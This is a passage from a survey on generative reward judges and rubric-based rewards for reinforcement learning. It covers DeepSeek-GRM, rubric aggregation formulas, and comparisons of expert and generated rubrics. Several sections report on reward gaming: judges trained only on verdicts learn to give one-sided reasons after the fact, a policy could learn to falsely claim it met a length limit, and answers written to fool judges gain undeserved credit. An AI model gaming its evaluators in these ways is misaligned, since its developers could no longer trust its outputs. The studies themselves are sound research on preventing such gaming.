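GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles, while Gemma, a weaker open model from Google, gained almost five points from its own principles and nine from the filtered set. On a second test, which measured instruction-following, neither model gained from its own principles and both gained a little over a point from the filtered ones. Because filtering required the answer key, these results show that good principles would help, but not how a judge could find them without it.

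Liu and colleagues trace the use of principles to Constitutional AI, but object that such constitutions are written by hand, limited in scope and inflexible. Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, writes new principles for every prompt. For the parent asking about a child's fever, the principles might prioritize medical accuracy and clear warning signs. The judge receives all the answers together, writes a critique of each one against those principles and gives each its own score from 1 to 10, which a program extracts from the text.

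The main version started from Gemma-2-27B, and the researchers trained it in two stages, a method they call Self-Principled Critique Tuning:

1. In *rejective fine-tuning*, an existing DeepSeek model judges each set of answers three times. The researchers discard judgements that fail to give the known best answer the highest score, and drop questions the model gets right all three times because they are too easy. In some cases they tell the model which answer is best, though it then sometimes takes shortcuts in its critique. The new judge learns to imitate the judgements that remain.
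2. In *reinforcement learning*, the new judge writes its own principles, critiques and scores. It receives +1 if the known best answer gets the highest score outright and −1 otherwise, and GRPO adjusts its parameters. When there is only one answer to judge, the score has to match a known label of correct or incorrect.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model had to be fairly strong. The researchers found training most stable with a coefficient of 0.08, twice the value in *DeepSeekMath*. With a weaker penalty, the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of question, such as those about harmlessness.

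Both training stages raised average accuracy across four benchmarks, from 66.1% after fine-tuning on general instructions alone to 68.8% after rejective fine-tuning and 69.9% after reinforcement learning. A trained judge that didn't write principles reached 67.5%. DeepSeek-GRM's principles also worked for other judges. GPT-4o scored 78.1% on Chat Hard with them, slightly better than with the principles filtered using the answer key.

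The reward of +1 or −1 depends only on which answer the judge scores highest. The judge gets the same reward for scoring the best answer 7 and another answer 6 as for scoring them 10 and 1, and the same reward whether its critique is sound or invented.

### Adding up several judgements

To get a more accurate score, Liu and colleagues sample k separate judgements and add up the scores that each answer receives:

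total for answer i = S_i1 + S_i2 + … + S_ik

Each judgement has its own principles, and the researchers shuffle the answers beforehand so that their order doesn't bias the result. Adding the scores together also makes them finer, because a single judgement has only ten possible scores, while the total of four can be any whole number from 4 to 40.

Some judgements will be poor, so the researchers train a second model, the meta reward model, to predict whether a judgement has picked the right answer. It is itself a scalar model. It rates all k judgements, and only the better-rated half count towards the total. In this invented example, k is 4:

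| Judgement | Main principle | Answer A | Answer B | Meta reward model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy | 8 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Completeness | 7 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | Amount of detail | 4 | 9 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Clarity | 6 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Total of all four | | 25 | 27 | |
| Total of judgements 1 and 2 | | 15 | 13 | |

Only one judgement scores B higher, but its five-point margin is enough for B to win when all the scores are added. The meta reward model rates that judgement lowest, so A wins when only the two top-rated judgements count. The method therefore depends on the meta reward model identifying bad judgements. Like the judge, it is trained on whether a judgement picked the known best answer, so its training treats a poor critique that happened to pick that answer as a good one.

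### How DeepSeek-GRM compared with other judges

Liu and colleagues tested the judges on four benchmarks. RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety, and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness. PPE has one part based on crowdsourced human preferences and another on tasks with checkable answers. The figures are percentages of cases in which the judge picked the best answer.

| Judge | RewardBench | PPE preferences | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
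|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (scalar) | 92.0 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| Scalar model built on Gemma-2-27B | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Pairwise written judge built on Gemma-2-27B | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 judgements | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
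| The same, with the meta reward model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

With 32 judgements and the meta reward model, DeepSeek-GRM had the best average, though it led on none of the four benchmarks. Most of the benefit of voting came from the first eight judgements. When the judge sampled its text at random, its average rose from 67.9% with one judgement to 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32.

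DeepSeek-GRM was weakest at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The scalar model built on Gemma beat it by almost seven points on the correctness part of PPE. On the code problems there, a single DeepSeek-GRM judgement was right 50.1% of the time, which is about chance. It often couldn't work out a solution itself, but it could compare an answer with a known one. When the researchers supplied the correct answer, its accuracy on the whole correctness part rose from 59.8% to 91.6%.

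On pairs from RMB, DeepSeek-GRM picked the more harmless answer 76.1% of the time, compared with 51.0% and 55.5% for two scalar models that the researchers built on Gemma. The scalar models were slightly better at judging helpfulness. Both scalar models learned from the same preference data, so a gap in that data may explain their weakness on harm. Still, although DeepSeek designed its judge for general use, it was comparatively good at the original safety task and comparatively poor at checking mathematics and code.

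Liu and colleagues also compared extra judgements with a larger judge. On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5% with 32 judgements combined by vote, against 88.4% for a single judgement from a 671-billion-parameter version. Adding the meta reward model raised the smaller judge's score to 89.8% with only eight judgements. However, the researchers lacked the computing resources to put the larger versions through reinforcement learning, and trained them on only 50,000 filtered judgements. The larger judge might have scored higher with the full training.

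All these figures measure how well judges pick the winning response in a test. The researchers left using DeepSeek-GRM as a reward in reinforcement learning to future work. Google's experiments showed that a more accurate preference model doesn't always train a better policy, so these scores are only indirect evidence of a better reward.

### Right verdicts with bad reasons

If a judge writes down its reasons, a developer can check whether they make sense. This is valuable only if the reasons are sound, and a judge rewarded with +1 for picking the right winner can get the +1 even when its reasons are unsound.

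*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models judging pairs of answers frequently picked the right winner but gave a flawed critique, whereas models solving mathematics problems very rarely reached a right answer through invalid reasoning. A judge choosing between two answers can be right by chance far more easily than a model solving a mathematics problem, which has a vast number of possible answers.

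*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem using comparisons for which human experts had explained their choice. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons. A judge then had to list five reasons before giving its verdict, and another model counted how many of the experts' reasons the judge had found. Each of the judge's reasons could match only one of the experts', so a vague remark couldn't earn credit several times.

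In one case, a user wanted short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. One answer left out the product's name and broke the limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, picked the other answer. o3 noticed the missing name and the broken limit, and found three of the experts' four reasons. The smaller o3-mini found none of the four, and praised the winner for its emoji and for a heading that claimed the advertisements were under 100 characters. A policy trained on such a judge could learn to add that heading even when its advertisements exceed the limit.

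Even the best models found only about 40% of the experts' reasons, though a judge can miss some of these and still judge well, because it may have good reasons that the expert didn't mention. The change during training is stronger evidence of poor reasoning. When Wang and colleagues trained a judge with rewards only for correct verdicts, its overlap with the experts' reasons fell from 25% to 21%, and remarks that praised the winner without comparing it to the loser rose from 18% of its reasons to 62%. The researchers use "deceptive alignment" to mean that a judge is right for the wrong reasons, although in AI safety the term usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' goals.

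Their remedy is to multiply two rewards:

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong) × (score for the reasons)

The judge's reasons score higher when the ones that match the experts' reasons come early in its list. Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the judge matches three of them, in positions 1, 2 and 5. For each match, the researchers calculate the fraction of the judge's reasons up to that point that match, then add these fractions and divide by four, the number of expert reasons. This gives (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.65. If the matches come in positions 3, 4 and 5, the score is only 0.36. A wrong verdict reduces the reward to zero, however good the reasons. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

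With the combined reward, the overlap rose to 37%, and the one-sided remarks almost disappeared. The verdicts were also more accurate, averaging 84.6% on two benchmarks, compared with 80.3% for the judge rewarded only for verdicts. On creative writing, which the training data had not covered in the same way, the overlap was 25%, compared with 24% for the untrained judge and 17% for the judge rewarded only for verdicts.

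The researchers then trained one policy with each judge. On a creative writing test, the policy trained with the new judge scored 69.1%, against 62.0% for the one trained with the verdict-only judge. On a set of hard general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. Better reasons therefore led to a clearly better reward on only one of the two tests.

This approach needs experts to explain their choices, which is expensive. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, replaced much of that work with a second AI judge. Their main judge, STEP-GRM, writes criteria for comparing two answers, decides which answer wins on each criterion, and then picks an overall winner. The second judge sees one criterion at a time and isn't shown the overall verdict, so that verdict can't bias its judgement. The main judge gets extra reward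 whenever the two agree on a criterion. The second judge is kept frozen, which prevents the two from learning the same mistakes together.

The same decline appeared when Chen and colleagues rewarded only the final verdict. The judge's accuracy at picking the winner rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. It seems to have learned to choose a winner and then fill in the criteria to match. The full method, which also used reference criteria during training, raised the two figures to 76.7% and 65.8%.

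The benefit to a finished policy was smaller. The researchers used different judges to choose training pairs for a seven-billion-parameter chat model. The model's average win rate on two tests was 48.8% with the larger version of STEP-GRM, 46.9% with the smaller version, and 47.1% with an ordinary scalar model. They tested judges of only four and eight billion parameters, so it is unclear to what extent larger judges need this kind of supervision.

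### What a written judgement costs

A scalar model scores a text in one pass, while a generative judge also does further computation for every token it writes, and repeats the writing for every vote. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that generative judges are much less efficient than scalar models of the same size, which hinders their use in large-scale reinforcement learning. Running eight judgements in parallel adds little waiting time, but it still requires generating about eight times as many tokens as one.

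If a judge scored each of the 9.2 million answers in *DeepSeekMath*'s training run separately 32 times, it would have to write almost 295 million critiques. Scoring several answers in one critique would reduce the number of critiques but make each one longer. Training the judge happens only once and takes modest computation by comparison. DeepSeek-GRM-27B took 34.8 hours to train on 128 graphics processors, or about 4,450 processor-hours. STEP-GRM's extra supervision increases the resources needed to train the judge, but not those needed to use it.

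The judge can learn to write longer judgements where they help. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-GRM's judgements grew longest on reasoning questions, where its accuracy also rose considerably, and became slightly shorter on safety questions. Liu and colleagues also suggest writing the principles for each prompt in advance and storing them. The judge would then write only the critiques during training, and every answer to a prompt would be judged by the same criteria.

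## Turning a rubric into a reward

A judge that checks an answer against a rubric gives several verdicts, but GRPO needs a single number. The rule for combining the verdicts affects what the policy learns, even if the criteria and verdicts stay the same.

### Adding up the verdicts

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI trained models on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood needs in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit of chemical quantity), but correcting the whole imbalance at once is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150.

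The rubric has seven criteria in four categories. The *essential* ones are to apply the formula correctly and to recommend about 150 milliequivalents. An *important* one is to explain why doctors should correct only part of the imbalance at first, and an *optional* one is to explain what one of the patient's readings means. The last category, *pitfall*, covers common mistakes, which in this case means giving the full dose without mentioning the risk of overcorrection.

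The usual way to combine the verdicts is a weighted average:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

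Suppose a shorter rubric has one criterion of each kind, and the policy writes four answers:

| Answer | Essential (1.0) | Important (0.7) | Optional (0.3) | Pitfall avoided (0.9) | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | +1.45 |
| B | yes | no | no | yes | 0.655 | −0.04 |
| C | no | yes | yes | yes | 0.655 | −0.04 |
| D | no | yes | yes | no | 0.345 | −1.38 |

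Suppose the essential criterion is recommending the right dose. Answer B does so but explains little, and it earns 1.9 of the 2.9 available points. Answer C explains everything well but recommends the wrong dose. It also earns 1.9, so training gives both answers the same reward. The essential criterion has the largest weight, but an answer can make up for missing it by meeting the important and optional ones.

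A verifiable reward doesn't have this problem. It amounts to a rubric with a single criterion, so a wrong answer can't earn points by meeting other criteria.

### Penalties for mistakes

Gunjal and colleagues reward an answer for avoiding a pitfall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives bad behaviours negative weights but ends up with the same arithmetic, because an answer that avoids one earns the weight's absolute value. Other developers subtract points instead. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, their open-source grading software, divide by the positive weights alone:

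r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ (positive w_j), limited to the range 0 to 1

For a pitfall, c_j is now 1 when the answer makes the mistake. With a weight of −0.9 for the pitfall, answers A to D score 1.00, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.05. The four GRPO advantages are exactly the same as before, although this scoring looks much harsher on D, because the two formulas differ only by a shift and a change of scale, and GRPO removes both.

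They do differ when the total falls below zero. An answer that makes the mistake totals −0.30 if it meets only the optional criterion and −0.45 if it meets none. The formula raises both totals to 0, so the policy can't learn that meeting the optional criterion was slightly better.

The wording of a pitfall also has to match the sign of its weight. One of Gunjal and colleagues' science rubrics says the answer "must not" make a certain false assumption, and gives this item a weight of −1. Under the subtracting formula, an answer would lose a point for avoiding the assumption. Gunjal and colleagues avoided this problem in training by using the category weights, which are all positive. But some of their other rubrics describe the mistake itself, and a positive weight would reward an answer for making it.

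### One score for the whole rubric

The judge can also read the whole rubric and give the answer a single score:

r = f(prompt, answer, rubric)

Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and the weighted average explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the criteria with their category labels, so nobody has to choose numerical weights. The judge rates the answer from 1 to 10, and the developer rescales the rating to between 0 and 1.

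Holistic scoring is also cheaper. Their rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average, so checking 16 answers to a prompt one criterion at a time takes about 120 calls to the judge, compared with 16 for holistic scores. Developers pay for these calls at every training step, whereas they pay to write the rubric only once. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a single call returns a separate score for every criterion, with partial credit, but waiting for the judge still took up most of each training step.

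A judge that considers all the criteria together may let one quality influence its view of another. Rao and Callison-Burch make a separate call for each criterion to avoid this and to see which criteria the judge handles unreliably. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) also gives an informal argument that when one verdict compares two answers on K equally weighted criteria, the information it carries about any one criterion shrinks by a factor of about K², to about a hundredth for ten criteria.

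That argument depends on the holistic judge also computing a weighted sum. A judge reading the whole rubric might instead decide that no explanation can make up for a wrong dose. If it rated answers A to D at 9, 7, 4 and 2, B's advantage would be +0.56 and C's −0.56. The drawback is that nobody can see exactly how the judge weighed the criteria.

### Training on rubrics in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues tested both methods on Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one set of policies on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI models that could see the reference answers wrote a rubric for each prompt. The policy then wrote 16 answers per prompt, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and GRPO updated the policy. Training ran for 300 steps.

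They compared the rubrics with two simpler rewards from the same judge. In direct scoring, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 and had only the prompt as context. In reference-based scoring, it also had the reference answer. They also tested a version that applied the same four general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, to every prompt.

The medical test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, reports that 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped develop it. Clinicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with about 48,000 criteria in total, and a language model checks answers against these criteria. The science test was GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

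The best rubric method beat direct scoring by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain could mean a rise from 20% to 26.2%. GPT-4o-mini judged both the training answers and the HealthBench answers, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from the policy learning to produce answers that this judge scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more convincing in this respect because the questions have known answers.

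Holistic scoring gave the best results overall, ahead of the weighted average. The general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. In the bicarbonate case, for example, a judge told to check for "correct information" would still have to work out the dose itself.

### How much came from the rubric

A rubric-based reward differs from direct scoring because it breaks quality into criteria, and those criteria contain information from a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences in a second experiment. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, which come with rubrics written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric methods in this comparison used holistic scoring.

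| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Direct scoring from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Scoring against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points over direct scoring, and giving it a rubric written without the reference raised it by 8.1. Using both raised it by 12.0, which is 4.2 points more than the reference alone. Either one alone gave about two-thirds of the total gain.

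Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method scored 32.0% on 1,000 prompts, against 31.7% for reference-based scoring. They give no margin of error for either figure, and so small a difference hardly supports their claim that the method "significantly surpasses" reference-based scoring. The 4.2-point advantage of rubrics written with reference answers is better evidence. The 1.1-point difference between AI-written and human-written rubrics doesn't establish which is better.

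The weights seemed to matter little. A policy trained with complete rubrics scored 37.2%, compared with 38.8% without the category labels and 37.2% without the pitfalls. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that AI-written pitfalls made no difference because it is hard to anticipate a model's mistakes. Small differences deserve caution here too, because a policy trained with complete rubrics scored 35.9% in the earlier test, apparently with the same recipe.

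Rubrics helped the smallest judge most. The policy trained with a seven-billion-parameter judge scored 26.7% when the judge used rubrics and 22.0% when it scored responses directly. With a 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the figures were 25.0% and 24.9%. A rubric can supply medical knowledge that a small judge lacks, though this doesn't explain why the larger judge gained almost nothing.

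### Safety and competence in the same rubric

Gunjal and colleagues describe HealthBench as a test of both safety and helpfulness, and its rubrics mix the two. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that physicians wrote two criteria for a case in which a parent writes only "My baby has a fever", and that one criterion requires a referral that isn't buried in a long answer. This is a safety requirement, since a parent who misses the referral may wait too long. But a model also needs the medical competence to know which babies need urgent care and the ability to write clearly enough for the parent to find the advice.

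The bicarbonate rubric also mixes safety with correctness. The full 780 milliequivalents could harm the patient, so recommending 150 is both the safe answer and the correct one. Gunjal and colleagues instructed a model to write rubrics in which "critical facts or safety checks" share one category and one weight. Once the formula adds up the points, the reward doesn't show which ones were for safety.

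Constitutional AI also combined harmlessness and helpfulness in a single score, but its labels for the two came from separate comparisons, so a developer could have removed the harm data and retrained. In a medical rubric, one criterion can test both, so removing the safety criteria would also remove some of the reward for medical skill.

An average over such a rubric can hide dangerous gaps. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that leading models had doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, yet were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. Training on the average can even widen these gaps. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a small Qwen model on medical rubrics, then tested it on separate criteria reflecting physician consensus. The model's score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 after training on summed verdicts, and to 36.7 after training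 on a holistic score for the same criteria, so holistic scoring again did better.

### What a pattern of verdicts reveals

Answers B and C tie because the sum keeps only their totals. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead use the whole pattern of verdicts. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, adapts a statistical model from educational testing, in which a candidate has an unknown ability and some exam questions reveal more about it than others. The method treats the answer as the candidate and the criteria as the questions.

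Each criterion has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. The probability that an answer of quality z meets criterion j is

P_j = Φ(a_j (z − b_j))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. An answer whose quality equals the criterion's difficulty has a 50% chance of meeting it. If a is large, the chance rises steeply around that point.

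The method then works as follows:

1. A small network reads the prompt and each criterion, and predicts a and b.
2. The judge decides which criteria each answer meets.
3. The training software finds the value of z that best explains an answer's verdicts, given a starting assumption that most values of z lie near zero.
4. That value becomes the answer's reward in GRPO, and the network updates its predictions from the new verdicts.

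Suppose all four criteria in the earlier example have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and z has a starting variance of 1. Answer B meets two criteria and gets a quality of 0.00, while C meets three and gets 0.47. If the essential criterion has discrimination 3 instead, B gets 0.20 and C gets 0.00.

So the method breaks the tie, but not always in favour of the answer with the essential fact, because it doesn't use the rubric's weights. A verdict's influence on the reward depends on how much it indicates about overall quality, which can differ from how much the criterion matters to a patient. If good and poor answers included a vital warning equally often, that criterion would have low discrimination and so little influence. The model also assumes that every criterion reflects one shared quality. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that rubrics with explicit trade-offs may need a model with several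 qualities, which seems to apply when caution competes with detail.

Their results are modest. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, a Qwen3.5-4B policy met an average of 75.1% of criteria across four datasets when trained with the new reward, and 73.4% when trained with the weighted average. On a smaller Qwen model the new reward was 0.2 points worse, and on Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.1 points better. They trained each policy only once, so the 1.7-point gain could partly be luck.

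The reduction in judging may be more useful. Once the training software has estimated each answer's quality, it can work out which unchecked criterion would be most informative and ask the judge about that one next. Checking half the criteria this way gave scores within 0.1 points of the ordinary method with every criterion checked. It also shortened each training step by about a quarter on the medical and science datasets.

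The weights can also mislead in an ordinary sum when a developer uses the judge's confidence instead of a plain yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for answers that meet it, minus its average score for answers that don't. A criterion's real influence is its weight times its gain. An essential criterion with a weight of 1.0 and a gain of 0.5 has an influence of 0.50. An important criterion with a weight of 0.7 and a gain of 0.9 has an influence of 0.63, so it counts for more than the essential one.

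Evening out the gains made the rankings less accurate. Even when the correct labels guided the adjustment, the share of answer groups that one judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because scaling up a criterion with a small gain also scales up its noise. Rounding each score to yes or no lowered the share to 31.4%, which Fan and colleagues link to the many ties that rounding creates. Their own method keeps the graded scores but limits how far any one criterion can separate two answers.

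### Criteria that other points can't replace

A developer can make the right dose a requirement in the formula. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, label each criterion essential or additional and set the whole reward to zero if the answer fails an essential one. In the worked example, A and B keep their rewards of 1.00 and 0.655, while C and D drop to zero. The advantages become +1.36, +0.56, −0.96 and −0.96, so the policy now learns to prefer the answer with the right dose.

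Other developers have built similar rules:

- *V-Rubrics* (2026), on answering questions about images, uses pitfalls as a veto. A confirmed mistake cancels the credit for everything else in the answer.
- *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns points only if the answer meets everything in it. If the essential criterion shares a group with the pitfall, C can no longer earn points for avoiding the pitfall, and its reward drops to 0.345.
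- *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) maps how the criteria depend on one another, because a plain sum treats them as unrelated. For example, an explanation of the dose deserves little credit if the dose is wrong.

Strict rules can slow learning early in training. If all four answers recommend the wrong dose and the rule reduces each reward to zero, GRPO gets no training signal from the prompt because the rewards are equal. The weighted average would still favour the answer with the best explanation. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues for keeping partial credit so that rewards vary whenever the answers differ in quality. A strict rule therefore suits a criterion that the policy already meets some of the time.

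### Scoring tools for checkable criteria

A fixed check may work for some criteria in a rubric but not others. A program can compare a recommended dose with 150, but it can't tell whether the answer explains the reason for caution. Yu and colleagues at Huawei built this distinction into rubrics for questions about images, charts and documents. In their judge's training data, 61% of the criteria were checkable.

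For a checkable criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the answer, such as a time, a list or a position in an image, and a program compares it with the correct value. For other criteria, the same model acts as a judge and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If every criterion is checkable, the method becomes ordinary training with verifiable rewards.

The extractor doesn't receive the correct value. If it were given 150 as the correct dose, it might report 150 for an answer that never gave a figure. Neither the extractor nor the judge receives the image, because a model that can work out the solution itself may credit the answer with a solution it doesn't contain.

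Yu and colleagues tested these precautions on 1,000 deliberately faulty answers. The table shows how often a faulty answer received credit it didn't deserve.

| Type of faulty answer | Full method | Extractor also sees the correct value | No checking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
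| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 22.4% | 21.2% |

On normal answers, all three versions were about 95% accurate, so a developer who tested only those would have seen no reason to add the program. The difference on other answers matters in reinforcement learning because training reinforces any behavior that earns undeserved credit.

The comparison program didn't make the checkable criteria safe from manipulation. Answers written to fool the judge received undeserved credit on 21.4% of those criteria, compared with 13.7% of the criteria that the judge decided alone. The program follows fixed rules, but it depends on a value that a language model extracts, and an answer can mislead that model.

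The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model that handles images and text, on three collections of questions. Before training, it averaged 73.5% over 15 benchmarks. Ordinary verifiable rewards, which checked only the final answer, raised the average to 76.4–77.4%, and the rubric method raised it to 77.7–78.2%. The rubric method also included the rule about essential criteria and a specially trained judge, so the difference can't all be attributed to the scoring tools.

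Some developers give the judge itself more information. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes earlier systems that add search results or the output of executed code. One of these systems sends the constraints in a user's instructions to a program and combines the program's result with a preference model's score. A judge with a search engine can look up a fact instead of recalling it, but it still has to decide whether the source supports the answer.

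## Who writes the rubrics, and how good they are

Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write the rubrics, including the bicarbonate rubric's criteria that the dose be 150 milliequivalents and that an answer explain the reason for caution. The models could see a reference answer. Training a policy with their rubrics worked about as well as training with physicians' rubrics, and better than training with rubrics written without the reference. Later comparisons of human and generated rubrics have been much less favourable to the generated ones.

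### Criteria written by experts

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts write rubrics at Surge AI, a company that sells human-made training data. An expert invents a realistic task with many linked requirements, such as making a staff schedule, and writes a reference answer and then the rubric. A second expert reviews the work, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. Each prompt has 10 to 40 criteria, with a median of 19.

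Before writing any criteria, the expert reads several models' answers and restates what the user wants. In one example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while summarising an economics article in fluent Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request would reward lists of beginner vocabulary.

The expert also tests each criterion on the judge. They grade the reference answer by hand and check that the judge gives the same verdict. Then they edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration. The fix was to define alliteration as the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words.

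Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 of these prompts, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. On held-out prompts, the trained model met 73.4% of the criteria, up from 57.9% and almost level with a Qwen model about 60 times its size that hadn't had this training. It also improved on two tests written by other teams, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, so it had learned more than how to satisfy Surge's own style of rubric. But this was a single training run. The researchers also didn't train another copy of the model on generated rubrics for the same prompts, so the experiment can't show how much the experts added, and Surge has a commercial interest in the answer.

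A thousand prompts at this density need roughly 20,000 criteria. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needed far less expert time. The researchers, who work at the investment company Vanguard, trained a model to rewrite users' questions so that a search system finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into one rubric with four criteria: keeping the user's intent, keeping important names and dates, being specific, and being well formed. They then compared the judge's scores with held-out expert grades.

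The judge gives each criterion a score s of 0, 1 or 2, and the reward combines the rubric with an automatic measure of the documents found:

R = a × R_retrieval + (1 − a) × Σ w_c s_c / 2

Graded scores make ties within a GRPO group rarer. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a model that succeeds on a tenth of its attempts fails all eight attempts in a group 43% of the time (0.9⁸). In the experiment, rewards differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward, and retrieval improved by up to 6–7%. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the expert criteria, because the automatic measure is also graded. The training questions came from the public Natural Questions collection rather than from finance. A single rubric works here because every prompt poses the same task, which isn't true of a general assistant's prompts.

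### Criteria written by a prompted model

The cheapest way to get a rubric is to ask a strong model for one. People write the instructions once and do nothing further for individual prompts. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 to write yes-or-no criteria that each test one thing, weight them from 1 to 3, and include in each criterion the facts needed to check it. For example, a criterion about Canada's capital has to include the answer, Ottawa. A model without a reference answer must therefore supply such facts, including the right dose of a drug, from memory.

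In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared such rubrics with human ones, using the same judges for both. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers, favouring hard cases, such as pairs where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Two annotators wrote criteria from the instruction alone, without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their criteria. The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer.

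| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The low scores without a rubric are partly due to the choice of hard pairs. The gap between the last two columns is more informative, and newer models barely narrowed it. Generating more criteria didn't help either. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, whereas Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two human-written criteria per prompt.

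The generated rubrics tended to miss requirements that the user hadn't stated. One user wanted Java code to convert every possible SQL query into the format of another database, MongoDB. The human rubric required the answer to state that covering all cases is unrealistic and to specify which cases it handles. The generated rubric called for particular software libraries and complete coverage, so the judge rejected the answer that stated its limits and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle everything.

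The gap was largest on safety questions. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy as a judge was 25.3% with generated criteria and 91.3% with human ones. The researchers attribute this to models failing to propose criteria that require a refusal. The test included only about 80 safety pairs, but the result is striking because harmlessness was the first thing developers trusted AI judges to label. Constitutional AI's judges were given principles that directed them to look for harm, while these models had to come up with that criterion themselves.

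Dhole and Agichtein, in *RubricRAG* (2026), found that a model wrote criteria closer to human ones when it was shown human rubrics for similar prompts or fine-tuned on human rubrics. Their comparison measures how closely the model's rubrics resemble human ones, but a rubric can be useful without resembling a physician's.

### When a rubric makes the judge worse

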